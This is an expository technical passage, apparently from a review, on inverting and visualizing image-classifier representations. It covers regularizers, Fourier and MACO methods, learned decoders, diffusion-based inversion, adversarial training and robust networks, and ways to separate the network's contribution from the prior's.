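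Total variation is better at removing visible noise than at excluding near-copies of photographs. With β = 2, a pair of neighbouring pixels that differ by two of the 255 colour steps adds only about 0.00006 to the penalty, while a single edge of half the brightness range adds 0.25. A faint adversarial pattern in a photograph therefore increases the total only slightly. Starting the search from noise helps because there is then no photograph for the result to stay close to.

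A related approach blurs the image after every step. This effectively penalizes higher spatial frequencies more, so it also removes edges and fine textures such as fur. *Feature Visualization* notes that a bilateral filter, which smooths an image but preserves its strong edges, works slightly better.

### Random transformations

The search can instead require an image to keep working when it moves slightly. With *jitter*, the program shifts the image by a random amount τ before each step, so that over many steps it minimises the average of

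‖Φ(shift(x, τ)) − Φ₀‖²

Suppose a network responds strongly to stripes one pixel wide because the bright ones line up with the positions its first layer samples. After a shift of one pixel, the dark stripes line up instead and the response reverses, so the two responses cancel when averaged. The response to a larger structure, such as an eye, usually changes much less over a few pixels. For a linear response, averaging over shifts is the same as blurring the gradient.

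Mahendran and Vedaldi set the range of the shifts to about a quarter of the distance between neighbouring entries of the representation. For AlexNet's last layers, this allows shifts of up to 7 pixels. They ran 300 steps with jitter and then 50 without it, which slightly improved the match. Jitter sharpened the larger structures, especially in activation maximisation.

The images in *Feature Visualization* needed more transformations. At each of 2,560 steps, the program shifted the image by up to 16 pixels, scaled it by up to 5%, rotated it by up to 5 degrees and shifted it again by up to 8 pixels. Olah and colleagues report that even small transformations can be very effective.

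These transformations suppress any detail that the network responds to only at an exact position, size or angle. Much of that detail is adversarial noise. But if a unit depends on exact alignment in photographs, the resulting images will make it seem more tolerant of misalignment than it is.

### Fourier methods and MACO

Any image is a sum of waves of different spatial frequencies. Each wave has a *magnitude* (its strength) and a *phase* (where its crests fall). A program can search over these waves instead of pixels and scale them so that low frequencies, which dominate photographs, change faster than high ones. *Feature Visualization* does this and also separates the correlated colour channels.

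Measuring x₂ in hundredths had the same effect in the two-variable example, moving the endpoint close to the natural preimage. A search can still build up the fine patterns if the gradient keeps pushing towards them. Olah and colleagues could not tell whether their change of coordinates only speeds up the search or also leads it to different solutions.

This approach works less well on newer networks. *Unlocking Feature Visualization for Deeper Networks with Magnitude Constrained Optimization* (Fel, Boissin and colleagues, 2023) used it to make an image for each of a vision transformer's 1,000 categories. The images had far more high-frequency content than photographs do, a problem the researchers did not see in older networks such as VGG.

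Their method, MACO, fixes every wave's magnitude at its average over natural images and optimises only the phases:

x = F⁻¹( r · e^(iφ) )

Here r is the fixed list of magnitudes, φ is the list of phases, and F⁻¹ adds the waves together to form the image. The approach is based on earlier experiments in which people relied more on phase than on magnitude to recognise objects. Fixing the magnitudes halves the number of values to optimise, and no penalty weight needs tuning. The program also crops the image at random and adds noise at each step.

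Fel and colleagues compared MACO with the older Fourier method on two vision transformers and a ResNet, using images made to activate 500 categories. Six other classifiers gave the intended label to 48% to 97% of MACO's images and 20% to 64% of the older method's. Other networks usually don't give the same label to images that exploit one network's peculiarities, so this is good evidence that MACO's images are less adversarial. MACO's images were also closer to real images by the *Fréchet inception distance* (FID), which compares the statistics of a standard network's activations on two sets of images. A lower FID is better, and for one of the transformers it was 231 for MACO and 250 for the older method. Both figures are much higher than those of the generative models described below, though the tests differed.

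MACO relies on random crops and noise, as well as fixed magnitudes, to keep adversarial inputs out. In a separate test, removing the crops and noise worsened MACO's FID from 208 to 325. The older method without its transformations scored 313. Removing them from MACO also raised the activation of the chosen category from 5.1 to 11.7, so the images that activated the network most were among the least realistic. Natural images contain some high frequencies, and MACO lets the search arrange these into patterns that the network is sensitive to.

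MACO also gives every image the same overall amount of fine detail. A clear sky has much less than the average photograph and a gravel path has much more, so MACO can't render either accurately. Fel and colleagues acknowledge that an informative image may need to depart from the natural spectrum, for instance to reveal a spurious pattern that the network relies on.

To test whether the images help people, they showed 174 participants two copies of a photograph, each with a different part hidden, and asked which copy would activate a given unit more. Participants who had seen MACO's images of the unit did significantly better than those who had seen the older method's images. The latter group did not differ significantly from people who had seen no images. The researchers also used MACO for feature inversion on the second-to-last layer of a vision transformer, but their measurements and the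 human study covered only activation maximisation.

### Typical activations

*VITAL* (2025) restricts the search by comparing the generated image's activations with those of real reference images. In each channel of the layers below the one being studied, it sorts both sets of activations by size before comparing them. Sorting discards the activations' positions, so the search can arrange objects freely but must produce a typical mix of strong and weak activations.

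This should heavily penalize the unusual activations of a noise-like image, but it may be less effective against a near-copy of a photograph. Feature adversaries aimed at a late layer of CaffeNet left most of the first layer's active units unchanged, so their early activations could still look typical.

### Decoders that return an average

A second network can learn to turn representations back into images. Dosovitskiy and Brox (2015), in *Inverting Visual Representations with Convolutional Networks*, trained such a *decoder* for each of several AlexNet layers, using photographs and their representations. Training minimised the squared difference between each photograph and the decoder's output. The best possible output under this measure is

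E[ x | Φ(x) = Φ₀ ]

which is the average of all natural images that have the target representation, weighted by how common they are. The program computes no gradient through AlexNet when it inverts a representation, so it can't follow the directions to which AlexNet is unusually sensitive. Inversion takes about 5 milliseconds, compared with 6 seconds for Mahendran and Vedaldi's search.

Dosovitskiy and Brox treat the blur in this average as a measure of what the representation discards. But an average of preimages may not be a preimage itself. For example, if Φ(x) = x² and the target is 1, the preimages are −1 and 1. If both are equally common, their average is 0, and Φ(0) is 0 rather than 1.

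Even from AlexNet's last layer, the decoder recovered colours and the rough positions of objects. Mahendran and Vedaldi's earlier search produced sharper images but lost both. The findings are compatible. The search shows that a network can represent images with different colours and layouts almost identically, and the decoder shows that the small remaining differences are enough to predict colour and position in real photographs. The mismatch left in the search's inversions may be large enough to hide those differences.

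An experiment by Dosovitskiy and Brox supports this explanation. They made green and blue versions of a photograph of a red apple, and the decoder recovered the colours from the last layer. In this and other examples, the reconstruction depended little on the five highest activations, which determine the network's top labels. Most of the information about the picture was in the small values for the other categories.

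Decoders can also supply details that the representation does not contain. Dosovitskiy and Brox trained decoders to invert SIFT, HOG and a third hand-designed representation, all computed from greyscale pictures and so containing no colour. The decoders still often coloured grass, trees and sky correctly because they had learned the usual colours of such things, though they occasionally got a colour wrong.

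### Searching a generator's codes

A generator turns a latent code v into an image G(v), so an inversion method can search for the code that minimises

‖Φ(G(v)) − Φ₀‖²

In the two-variable example, a perfect generator of natural data would produce only points of the form (v, 0). The search would then have to end at v = 1, whatever its starting point.

Zhang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Unlocking Visual Secrets*, searched the codes of a diffusion model for 1,500 steps. To keep the codes within the generator's normal range, they rescaled each one to a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. They also kept a small penalty on total variation. For comparison, they searched over pixels directly and over the input of the diffusion model's decoder, which skips the gradual removal of noise. On 100 ImageNet photographs inverted from ResNet-50, the average structural similarity to the original, where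 1 means identical, was:

| Search over | Layer 12 | Layer 24 | Layer 36 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pixels | 0.85 | 0.62 | 0.09 |
| Decoder inputs | 0.92 | 0.88 | 0.70 |
| Diffusion model's codes | 0.96 | 0.95 | 0.88 |

The generator mattered most at the deepest of these layers, where the search over pixels almost completely failed. At layer 48, even the diffusion model needed a text prompt. The similarity was 0.03 without one and 0.54 when the researchers added a simple description of the background, such as "blue sky" or "snow".

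The prompt gave the search information that didn't come from the representation. Any correct information is useful to someone trying to recover a private photograph, as in Zhang and colleagues' work, but the improvement is misleading for someone studying the network, because a sky in the result may come from the prompt. In another test, a prompt about a yellow pickup described the object poorly, and the inversion became worse.

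### FeatInv

A diffusion model can also learn to take a representation as input, so no search is necessary. In *FeatInv*, Neukirch, Vielhaben and Strodthoff (2025) trained a separate diffusion model for each of three classifiers: ResNet-50, the newer convolutional network ConvNeXt, and the vision transformer SwinV2. Each model's input is the classifier's last representation that still records where things are in the image. For ResNet-50, this is a 7 by 7 grid with 2,048 numbers at each position.

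The program stretches the grid to 32 by 32 positions, and a small convolutional network converts the values at each position into 320 numbers. These go into a *ControlNet*, a trainable copy of parts of the diffusion model, MiniSD. The ControlNet's outputs are added to MiniSD's, and MiniSD's own weights stay fixed. The connecting layers start at zero, so training begins with MiniSD's normal behaviour and the ControlNet gradually learns to use the features. The text prompt is always the same and describes only a high-quality image.

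Neukirch and colleagues inverted 10,000 photographs, ten from each ImageNet category. In the table, feature similarity is the cosine of the angle between the original features and those of the result, so 1 means the same direction:

| | ResNet-50 | ConvNeXt | SwinV2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feature similarity | 0.40 | 0.61 | 0.57 |
| Original's top label comes first | 63% | 76% | 81% |
| Original's top label is in the top five | 87% | 94% | 95% |
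| FID | 12.3 | 7.1 | 11.6 |
| Feature similarity, pooled features | 0.09 | 0.18 | 0.14 |
| Original's top label comes first, pooled features | 22% | 18% | 23% |

The pooled versions average the features over all positions before inversion, much like RCDM, an earlier diffusion method that inverts a pooled representation. These versions often captured the general content but lost the composition.

The low FIDs are good evidence that the full method's images look natural, but the images match the features only moderately well. Label agreement is weaker evidence than it may appear. As a baseline, the researchers gave MiniSD only the name of each category, without any features, and the three classifiers still gave the intended label to 68%, 71% and 72% of the images. A correct label therefore shows that the category was preserved. The visible resemblance in layout, colour and detail is better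 evidence that the method uses the rest of the representation.

Neukirch and colleagues also tested each set of images on the other classifiers. The percentages that kept their top label were:

| Features from | Tested on ResNet-50 | Tested on ConvNeXt | Tested on SwinV2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 63% | 60% | 65% |
| ConvNeXt | 72% | 76% | 80% |
| SwinV2 | 77% | 79% | 81% |

These images don't depend on the peculiarities of one classifier. ResNet-50 even did better on images made from SwinV2's features than on those made from its own. By contrast, when feature adversaries were made for one network, other networks rarely gave them the guide's label.

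The reconstructions from ConvNeXt and SwinV2 closely resembled the originals, including their colours. Those from ResNet-50 usually preserved the content and composition but not the exact colours and textures. The researchers attribute this mainly to differences between the representations. MiniSD and the ImageNet photographs used to train the ControlNet still restrict the reconstructions. On artistic pictures unlike those photographs, the method kept the content but changed the style more. Each new network or layer needs its own training run, which took 45 to 60 hours on two GPUs.

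### Flow matching with predicted uncertainty

FeatInv starts from random noise unrelated to the features, whereas Perera and colleagues start from their estimate of the images that fit them. Like many diffusion models, their method works with compressed codes instead of pixels.

One network predicts the average code μ for the given features f, and another predicts how codes spread around it. The method then draws a starting code

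z₀ = μ(f) + Aε

where ε is random noise and the matrix A determines both how much each value varies and which nearby values vary together. If the features leave the course of an edge uncertain, for instance, all the values along that edge should change together.

A third network learns to turn this starting code, z₀, into the code of a realistic image, using a technique called *flow matching*. For each training photograph, the program draws a straight line from z₀ to the photograph's true code, z₁, and the network learns to predict the direction z₁ − z₀ from points along the line. To invert new features, the program follows the predicted directions in small steps and decodes the endpoint. The network receives the features at every step, so they guide the whole path as well as its start.

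If the program takes only one step, it returns approximately the average code, and its output resembles a squared-error decoder's. For ConvNeXt, the one-step images were closer to the originals in pixel values than those made with 20 network evaluations, but their FID was 50.8 rather than 4.2 because they were blurred.

Perera and colleagues trained their method on 68,410 ImageNet photographs and tested it on 4,474 others. The five networks included classifiers (ConvNeXt and Swin), a network trained without labels (DINOv3) and two trained on images with text (SigLIP 2 and PE). The researchers also retrained FeatInv under the same conditions. The table gives LPIPS, the distance fitted to human judgements of similarity; MUSIQ, an automatic quality score that ignores the original; and the cosine distance between the features of the result and the target. The first number in each pair is for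 their method and the second for FeatInv:

| Network | LPIPS (lower is better) | MUSIQ (higher is better) | Feature distance (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ConvNeXt | 0.171 / 0.346 | 68.3 / 71.9 | 0.052 / 0.073 |
| Swin | 0.159 / 0.301 | 68.3 / 71.5 | 0.591 / 0.654 |
| DINOv3 | 0.193 / 0.375 | 68.4 / 70.5 | 0.041 / 0.063 |
| SigLIP 2 | 0.197 / 0.391 | 68.6 / 72.2 | 0.282 / 0.350 |
| PE | 0.154 / 0.306 | 68.0 / 71.4 | 0.113 / 0.171 |

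The new method also had the lowest FID of the methods tested on every network, between 3.9 and 5.0. Most of the improvement did not come from modelling which values vary together. Using the same amount of independent noise for every value raised LPIPS on ConvNeXt only from 0.171 to 0.175. Starting from noise unrelated to the features raised it to 0.197, and withholding the features from the third network raised it to 0.212.

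### Why a sharper image can explain less

FeatInv had the higher quality score on all five networks, but its images were much less like the originals and matched the features less closely. A generator can make an image look better by adding sharp details that the representation doesn't determine, so those details aren't evidence of what the network retained.

Compression shows this more clearly. When Perera and colleagues heavily compressed ConvNeXt's features, its accuracy fell by only 0.8 percentage points, but the distance (LPIPS) between the recovered images and the originals roughly doubled, from 0.171 to 0.353. The FID rose to 10.3, still close to the 8.7 that FeatInv achieved with uncompressed features. The images therefore stayed fairly realistic while much more of their content was wrong. The loss of information would have been easier to see in a blurred average.

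The strictest restriction is to choose only from real photographs. The researcher searches a collection for the photographs whose representations are closest to the target. The results are sharp, and none will be adversarial unless someone has put an adversarial image in the collection. But even the closest photograph may match poorly, and it will contain many details unrelated to the match.

### Using the original computation

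*From Preimage Search To Source-Grounded Feature Inversion* (2026) proposes a way to avoid choosing among preimages. It argues that preimage search leaves out the computation that produced the representation, which another prior cannot replace. The method traces the selected feature back through the network's local behaviour at the original image.

Mahendran and Vedaldi distinguished inversion from an earlier technique, DeConvNet, which uses information from intermediate layers. DeConvNet helps to show how a network arrived at an output, while inversion from the representation alone shows what information the output preserves.

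The source-grounded method may also rely on assumptions about the input, in another form. In a simplified linear case, it can coincide with Wiener inversion, a standard formula that uses the covariance of the inputs (how much each one varies and how they vary together). In the two-variable example without noise, that formula gives the most probable preimage, which again depends on the assumed spread of each variable.

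### Several answers instead of one

Comparing many randomly drawn inversions can reveal which details the representation determines, but a single inversion can't. For example, inversions of a bird photograph might all show the same species in different poses.

Mahendran and Vedaldi inverted an abstract picture four times from late layers of a VGG network, starting each search from different noise. The texture stayed much the same, but the colours of individual patches and the number and direction of the edges changed completely. A single inversion would have suggested that the layer retained a particular arrangement of patches.

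*Feature Visualization* gives a similar example for activation maximisation. A single image suggested that a unit in GoogLeNet detected the tops of dogs' heads. The researchers then generated several images at once, adding a reward for differences between them. Some had no eyes, and one had edges that curved the other way, which suggested that the unit responded mainly to fur. Real photographs broadly confirmed this. One that activated the unit showed a spoon with a colour and texture like dog fur. The reward can also introduce unrelated features, so the generated images aren't a fair sample of everything that activates the unit.

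Random draws from a good generative model come closer to a fair sample, provided that the model covers all the images that fit the features. But the draws can also agree because of the prior. If Dosovitskiy and Brox had sampled many coloured images from a greyscale representation of a lawn, nearly all would probably have had green grass, although the representation contained no colour. One way to look for such effects is to invert the same target under different priors. *Beyond Hierarchical Alignment* (2026), which studies representations predicted from electrical recordings of brain activity, does this with a direct search over pixels, an untrained image-generating network and a diffusion model trained on ImageNet.

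## What changes when the network is trained to resist perturbations?

Natural-image priors and decoders restrict the images that an inversion can return, whereas *adversarial training* changes the network itself by training it on perturbed images. The resulting *robust network* can give recognisable inversions even when the search uses no penalty, random transformations or image generator.

### Training on worst-case images

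Ordinary training looks for weights θ that make the average loss on the training images small. Adversarial training looks for weights that keep the loss small after the worst perturbation within a budget:

min over θ of E[ max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of L_θ(x + δ, y) ]

E is the average over training images x with labels y. The inner maximisation is an attack on the current network, and the outer minimisation is the training.

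Nobody can solve the inner problem exactly for a deep network, so training programs approximate the solution with a short run of PGD. Engstrom and colleagues trained ResNet-50 networks with an l2 budget of 3, which is about two colour steps per value if the perturbation is spread evenly over the image. For each batch of images, their program holds the weights fixed and runs PGD for seven steps of length 0.5. It then updates the weights to lower the loss on the perturbed images, using the original labels.

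The weights change after every batch, so each attack has to be computed anew. With seven attack steps, each weight update takes eight gradient computations, compared with one in ordinary training. Weaker attacks can be enough for much of the training. In *Revisiting Adversarial Training at Scale*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2024) used one-step attacks on small images for most of the training and three-step attacks on full-size images at the end. For one vision transformer, this gave the same accuracy under attack (52.5%) as using three steps throughout, with half the computation.

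### The same search on a robust network

Engstrom and colleagues adjusted a photograph until an ordinary ResNet-50's representation of it matched that of another photograph, and the starting photograph hardly changed. They then ran the same search on a robust ResNet-50, again using the second-to-last layer and no image prior. The search took 10,000 steps. Its limit of 1,000 on the distance moved had no effect, because even an all-black and an all-white image of 224 by 224 pixels are only 388 apart.

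With the robust network, the results resembled the target photographs in their main features, though not in every detail, whichever photograph the search started from. Searches that started from random noise also produced recognisable versions of the target, which they did not do with the ordinary network. Most of these experiments used Restricted ImageNet, which has nine groups of animals, but the results on all of ImageNet were similar.

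Robust training only covers perturbations up to length 3, so an unrestricted search might still find a near-copy of the starting photograph slightly farther away. To check this, Engstrom and colleagues limited the search to a distance r from the start and gradually raised r. For each limit they measured the remaining mismatch,

‖Φ(x + δ) − Φ(x_g)‖ / ‖Φ(x_g)‖

where x_g is the target photograph. A small r was enough for the ordinary network, but with the robust network the search couldn't match the target closely until r was much larger than 3. Even under tight limits that kept the match poor, some visible features of the target appeared in the image.

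Engstrom and colleagues suggest that, for a robust network, two images may have to look alike to have similar representations. The test supports this only for images PGD can find, and a stronger search might still find an image that looks different but has a similar representation.

### Unfamiliar images and single units

Engstrom and colleagues tested whether a robust network's inversions look natural only because the search tends to produce the animals that the network learned to recognise. They inverted photographs from ImageNet categories outside the nine training groups, as well as structured random patterns. Starting from noise, the search consistently returned images that resembled these targets. The layer must therefore retain general visual information, so the clear results can't come only from what the network learned about those animals.

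The researchers also inverted mixtures of two representations,

λΦ(x₁) + (1 − λ)Φ(x₂)

for values of λ between 0 and 1. With the robust network, the images changed gradually from one photograph into the other, without the double-exposure effect of averaging pixels. With the ordinary network, they looked much like averaged pixels.

Activation maximisation improved too. The program ran for 200 steps to increase the activation of one unit in the representation, again without a prior. With an ordinary network, the result often looked meaningless or resembled the starting image. Random shifts and rotations made the images from an ordinary VGG16 clearer, but they were still much harder to interpret than those from the robust ResNet-50.

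In the robust network, searching for an image that strongly activated a given unit produced the same recognisable pattern whether the search started from different photographs or from noise. The test photographs that activated the unit most also contained the pattern, so it wasn't just a product of the search. Stopping the search early added the pattern to a photograph while preserving the rest, which let the researchers give animals stripes or red limbs. Their evidence consists of example images, and they do not measure how many of the layer's 2,048 units have such a clear meaning.

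### Decoders for robust features

Rojas-Gomez, Yeh and colleagues (2021), in *Inverting Adversarially Robust Networks for Image Synthesis*, measured how much robust training improves reconstruction. They trained decoders of the same design to invert ordinary and robust versions of three classifiers. Their main measure was the peak signal-to-noise ratio (PSNR), which rises as the squared error between the original pixels and the reconstruction falls. In each pair below, the first number is for ordinary features and the second for robust ones:

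| Classifier and decoder training | PSNR in decibels (higher is better) | Structural similarity (higher is better) | LPIPS (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet, pixel error only | 17.6 / 19.9 | 0.45 / 0.51 | 0.62 / 0.60 |
| AlexNet, pixel and feature error plus a realism score | 15.1 / 17.2 | 0.31 / 0.36 | 0.55 / 0.57 |
| VGG-16, pixel and feature error | 18.4 / 21.1 | 0.47 / 0.54 | 0.33 / 0.23 |
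| WideResNet on CIFAR-10, pixel and feature error | 17.4 / 22.1 | 0.59 / 0.81 | 0.25 / 0.23 |

The 2.3-decibel gain in the first row corresponds to a squared error about 40% lower, and the WideResNet's gain corresponds to one about two thirds lower. The only measure that got worse was LPIPS for AlexNet, in the setup where a second network also scored how realistic the decoder's images looked.

Both decoders in a pair had the same design and training method, so the difference between them must come mainly from the features, not from what decoders learn about photographs. In the first row, robust features gave better reconstructions even though the decoder's training didn't use AlexNet's gradient, so robust training must also change what the layer retains or make that information easier to decode.

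The robust AlexNet decoder also handled unfamiliar image sizes better. When the researchers enlarged photographs tenfold, its PSNR rose from 17.2 to 24.0, while the ordinary decoder's fell from 15.1 to 13.1. The robust decoder also outperformed Engstrom and colleagues' pixel search on a robust AlexNet, with a structural similarity of 0.36 compared with 0.18.

More robustness didn't always help. Rojas-Gomez and colleagues trained AlexNet with several perturbation budgets and inverted each version:

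| Relative training budget | 0 | 0.5 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary accuracy | 53.7% | 49.9% | 43.8% | 39.8% | 36.3% |
| PSNR | 13.1 | 14.4 | 15.5 | 15.5 | 15.6 |
| Structural similarity | 0.20 | 0.26 | 0.30 | 0.26 | 0.25 |
| LPIPS | 0.66 | 0.63 | 0.61 | 0.63 | 0.64 |

Structural similarity and LPIPS were best at a budget of 2. By then the classifier had already lost about ten percentage points of accuracy.

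### Why the adversarial shortcut disappears

For a small l2 budget ε, the worst perturbation raises the loss by about ε‖∇ₓL‖₂, so adversarial training works roughly like a penalty on the length of the gradient. The penalty is the same in every direction, but the network must stay sensitive to changes that distinguish the classes to classify anything. In directions in which natural data hardly vary, it can usually become less sensitive with little loss of accuracy.

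In the two-variable example, one can calculate the effect exactly. Suppose that a linear network computes w₁x₁ + w₂x₂, that the correct output is x₁, and that x₂ is zero in all the data. Ordinary training then leaves w₂ undetermined. Under an l2 budget of ε, the worst squared error is

( |w₁ − 1| · |x₁| + ε√(w₁² + w₂²) )²

Any nonzero w₂ increases this error without any benefit. As long as ε is smaller than the average size of x₁, the best weights are exactly (1, 0).

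With the original weights, (1, 10), a search from (2, 0) for an image whose representation is 1 ended at a feature adversary 0.1 away. With the robust weights, the same search ended at the natural preimage (1, 0), a distance of 1 away. This matches the test with a growing limit, in which only the robust network required a large change to the image.

Adversarial training removes excessive sensitivity, but information that a network ignores still can't be recovered from its representation. In the example, the new search starts at (3, −2) and ends at (1, −2). Its x₁ is now correct, but x₂ keeps its starting value because the network ignores it.

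### Perceptually aligned gradients

The input gradient of a robust network, displayed as a picture, often highlights recognisable parts of the object, whereas an ordinary network's gradient looks like noise. Researchers call the recognisable kind *perceptually aligned gradients*. They matter for inversion because the search builds its image from gradients.

Srinivas, Bordt and Lakkaraju (2023), in *Which Models have Perceptually-Aligned Gradients?*, tested an explanation based on the data manifold. Let g be the gradient of one of the classifier's outputs and g_off the part of it that points off the manifold. They consider the share

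‖g_off‖² / ‖g‖²

In the two-variable example, the off-manifold share of the gradient's squared length is 99% for the weights (1, 10) and zero for (1, 0). A small share means the gradient lies mostly along the manifold. For very small random noise with the same strength in every direction, this share also equals the average squared change in the output from off-manifold noise, divided by the average squared change from all the noise. A network that is relatively insensitive to off-manifold noise must therefore have a gradient that lies mostly along the manifold. This is a mathematical identity, so it can't show whether robust training produces such a network.

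Srinivas and colleagues trained ResNet-18 networks on CIFAR-10 to increasing levels of robustness, using adversarial training and other methods, including a penalty on the gradient's length. They estimated the manifold's directions with an autoencoder, then perturbed images by a fixed length either along the manifold or perpendicular to it.

Networks with little or no robust training were more sensitive to changes perpendicular to the manifold than to changes along it. The perturbations had a fixed length, so the much larger number of off-manifold directions doesn't by itself explain this difference. As robustness increased, sensitivity to perpendicular changes fell steadily, while sensitivity to changes along the manifold at first stayed about the same. Beyond a certain point, sensitivity along the manifold also fell, and accuracy dropped sharply.

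The researchers then compared the gradients with a diffusion model's *score*, the direction in which a slightly noisy image becomes more probable. They measured the resemblance with LPIPS and found three regimes:

- with weak robustness, the networks were accurate but their gradients didn't resemble the score;
- with intermediate robustness, they were still accurate and their gradients resembled it most;
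- with excessive robustness, both the accuracy and the resemblance declined.

Rojas-Gomez and colleagues also got their best reconstructions, by two of their three measures, from networks with intermediate robustness. If a network's gradient points roughly towards more probable images, each step of an unrestricted search will tend to make the image more natural, which would explain the clear inversions.

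The evidence for this explanation is good but indirect. Srinivas and colleagues tested gradients rather than complete inversions, and an autoencoder gives only a rough estimate of the manifold. LPIPS is meant for comparing images, so it is an uncertain way to compare gradients. Srinivas and colleagues acknowledge having no rigorous theory of why robust training has this effect.

They also argue that an ideal classifier's gradient covers only part of the data manifold. If backgrounds don't help distinguish cats from dogs, the classifier can ignore them, even though they vary greatly in natural photographs. To test this, the researchers added an unrelated letter "A" to images of handwritten digits. Sensitivity to noise on the letter, relative to noise on the digit, was much lower in a robust network than in an ordinary one. A clear inversion may therefore be reliable about the object but much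 less reliable about its surroundings.

### A robust network is a different network

Engstrom and colleagues prefer robust networks to natural-image priors because the search for a matching image then needs no added assumptions. But they also describe robustness as a prior on what a network learns, chosen to make it ignore changes that people ignore. Training therefore introduces the assumptions that the search no longer needs. An inversion can then be faithful to the robust network, but it doesn't explain an ordinary network trained on the same photographs.

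The two kinds of network behave differently even on unaltered images. The accuracies of the ResNet-50 networks were:

| Data and training | No attack | l2 attack with a budget of 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Restricted ImageNet, ordinary | 98.0% | 4.7% |
| Restricted ImageNet, robust | 92.4% | 81.9% |
| ImageNet, ordinary | 76.1% | 0.1% |
| ImageNet, robust | 57.9% | 35.2% |

On at least 18% of ImageNet's test photographs, therefore, the ordinary network was right and the robust one wrong.

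Part of the loss in accuracy may come from ignoring faint patterns that predict labels. In the earlier example of a useful, non-robust feature, the best ordinary classifier used the sign of x₁ + 100x₂ and was right 92% of the time. Adversarial training with an l∞ budget of 0.02 would give x₂ a weight of zero, because an attacker can more than reverse the average difference in x₂ between the classes. Accuracy would then be 84%, with or without an attack. Inverting this robust classifier would reveal nothing about x₂, although the ordinary classifier relies heavily on it.

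In *VanillaBench*, Bunzel (2026) examined the loss of accuracy across 186 robust models. The robust models were less accurate than ordinary networks of exactly the same design, where published results for these were available, by an average of 7.9 percentage points on CIFAR-10 and 8.5 on ImageNet under the usual l∞ budgets. On CIFAR-100, which has 100 categories instead of ten, the gap was 14.0 points. Some of the robust models had extra training data, so these figures may understate the accuracy lost to robust training itself.

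### The best robust accuracy in 2026

RobustBench, a public leaderboard, ranks robust networks by their accuracy under AutoAttack, with corrections when a stronger attack succeeds. The table combines its CIFAR-10 results from April 2026 with the best ImageNet results in Bunzel's survey and in Wang and colleagues' paper:

| Network | No attack | Under attack |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 (8/255), ordinary WideResNet | 94.8% | 0% |
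| CIFAR-10 (8/255), Mądry and colleagues' network | 87.1% | 44.0% |
| CIFAR-10 (8/255), best network on the leaderboard | 93.7% | 73.7% |
| ImageNet (4/255), best network in Bunzel's survey | 78.8% | 62.1% |
| ImageNet (4/255), Wang and colleagues' largest network | 83.9% | 71.0% |

The leading CIFAR-10 network comes from *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* and was trained on an additional 300 million synthetic images. *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) also lists it first. Another network, MeanSparse, scored 75.3% under AutoAttack, but an attack adapted to its unusual processing step lowered its score to 73.1%. The ImageNet network that scored 62.1% uses the same step, so its score may also be too high.

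Wang and colleagues' network has about a billion weights and was trained on more than a billion images. Its robust accuracy of 71.0%, reported in 2024, is the highest in Bunzel's survey. Its accuracy on unperturbed images is also high for a robust network, but about seven points below the best ordinary network's 91.0%.

Even these networks remain vulnerable to small perturbations. Attacks reduced the accuracy of the best CIFAR-10 network by 20 percentage points and that of Wang and colleagues' network by 13. A change of only a few colour steps can therefore still produce a wrong answer for many photographs, and a clear inversion of one image doesn't guarantee that the network is robust around another.

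### Clear inversions and human categories

Robust networks give recognisable inversions, but this doesn't prove that they respond to images much as people do. Gaziv and colleagues found some evidence that they do, since image changes guided by a robust network often altered what people saw. Reznik, Sipper and colleagues (2026) ran a more demanding test on four robust ImageNet classifiers in *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*.

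For each pair of classifiers, the researchers searched an image generator's codes for pictures that the two networks labelled differently, each with high confidence. One network might label a picture a lion and the other a race car. Sixty people then chose between the two labels for 1,008 pictures, with ten people judging each. The majority choice of the other participants predicted an individual's answer about 86% of the time. On the pictures made with it, each network predicted the answer only 49% to 51% of the time.

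The average had to be near 50%, because exactly one of the two networks agreed with each choice. The result still shows that none of the four networks was consistently closer to human judgement than the others. Seventeen other robust networks, which were not used to make the pictures, provide a fairer comparison. They agreed with individual participants 67.3% of the time on average, while participants agreed with each other 81.3% of the time.

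Reznik and colleagues chose pictures on which robust networks disagree, so the gap is probably smaller for ordinary photographs. But the experiment shows that robust networks can give confident, conflicting answers about a picture that people find fairly easy to classify. A recognisable inversion is therefore weak evidence that a network draws category boundaries where people do.

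## How can one tell the network's share of an inverted image from the prior's?

Ordinary networks usually need a prior to give recognisable inversions. The prior excludes adversarial inputs, but it may also contribute more to a convincing image than the network does. In *High Fidelity Visualization of What Your Self-Supervised Representation Knows About*, Bordes, Balestriero and Vincent (2021) trained a diffusion model to turn a network's representations into pictures. When the network had been trained for only one pass through its images, the representation of a parrot produced pictures of vehicles in similar colours. At that stage the network retained mostly colour and texture, so the vehicles came from the diffusion model.

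In the two-variable example, one can calculate how much the network and the prior each contribute. The representation is x₁ + 10x₂, and natural inputs vary independently around zero with standard deviations of 1 and 0.01. Knowing the representation removes 99% of the variance in x₁ but only 1% of the variance in x₂. A generator that draws a random natural preimage still gives x₂ a definite value, and that value comes almost entirely from the prior. Nobody can do this calculation for photographs, so researchers rely on less direct tests.

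### Re-encoding

*Re-encoding* means passing the inverted image x* through the network again and comparing Φ(x*) with the target Φ₀. If the two are far apart, the image doesn't account for the target, even if it looks natural.

A close match is much weaker evidence, because feature adversaries are built to match. *LOTS about Attacking Deep Features* (2016) describes a similar attack that moves an image towards any representation the attacker specifies, even one that no real image produced.

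A mild prior doesn't solve the problem. In *From Preimage Search To Source-Grounded Feature Inversion*, Shu inverted ResNet18's representations of 16 photographs, using random shifts and a penalty on rough images. The results' representations had an average cosine similarity of 0.958 to the targets, but their pixels had an average similarity of only 0.035 to those of the original photographs. Results from different random starts had an average similarity of 0.101 to each other.

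An inverted image can match the target representation even when the image comes entirely from the prior. If a faulty network gives every input the same representation, any photograph that a generator produces will match the target exactly. A useful test must therefore compare the distance between the inverted image's representation and the target with the distances between the representations of natural images.

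Bordes and colleagues use a rank test to separate the network's share from the prior's. Their inversion method, the *Representation-Conditioned Diffusion Model* (RCDM), usually inverts the 2,048 numbers that a ResNet-50 produces after averaging over positions. An extra layer reduces these to 512 numbers, which adjust the activations in every block of the diffusion model as it removes noise. Each network needs its own RCDM, which learns from photographs and their representations without following gradients through the network.

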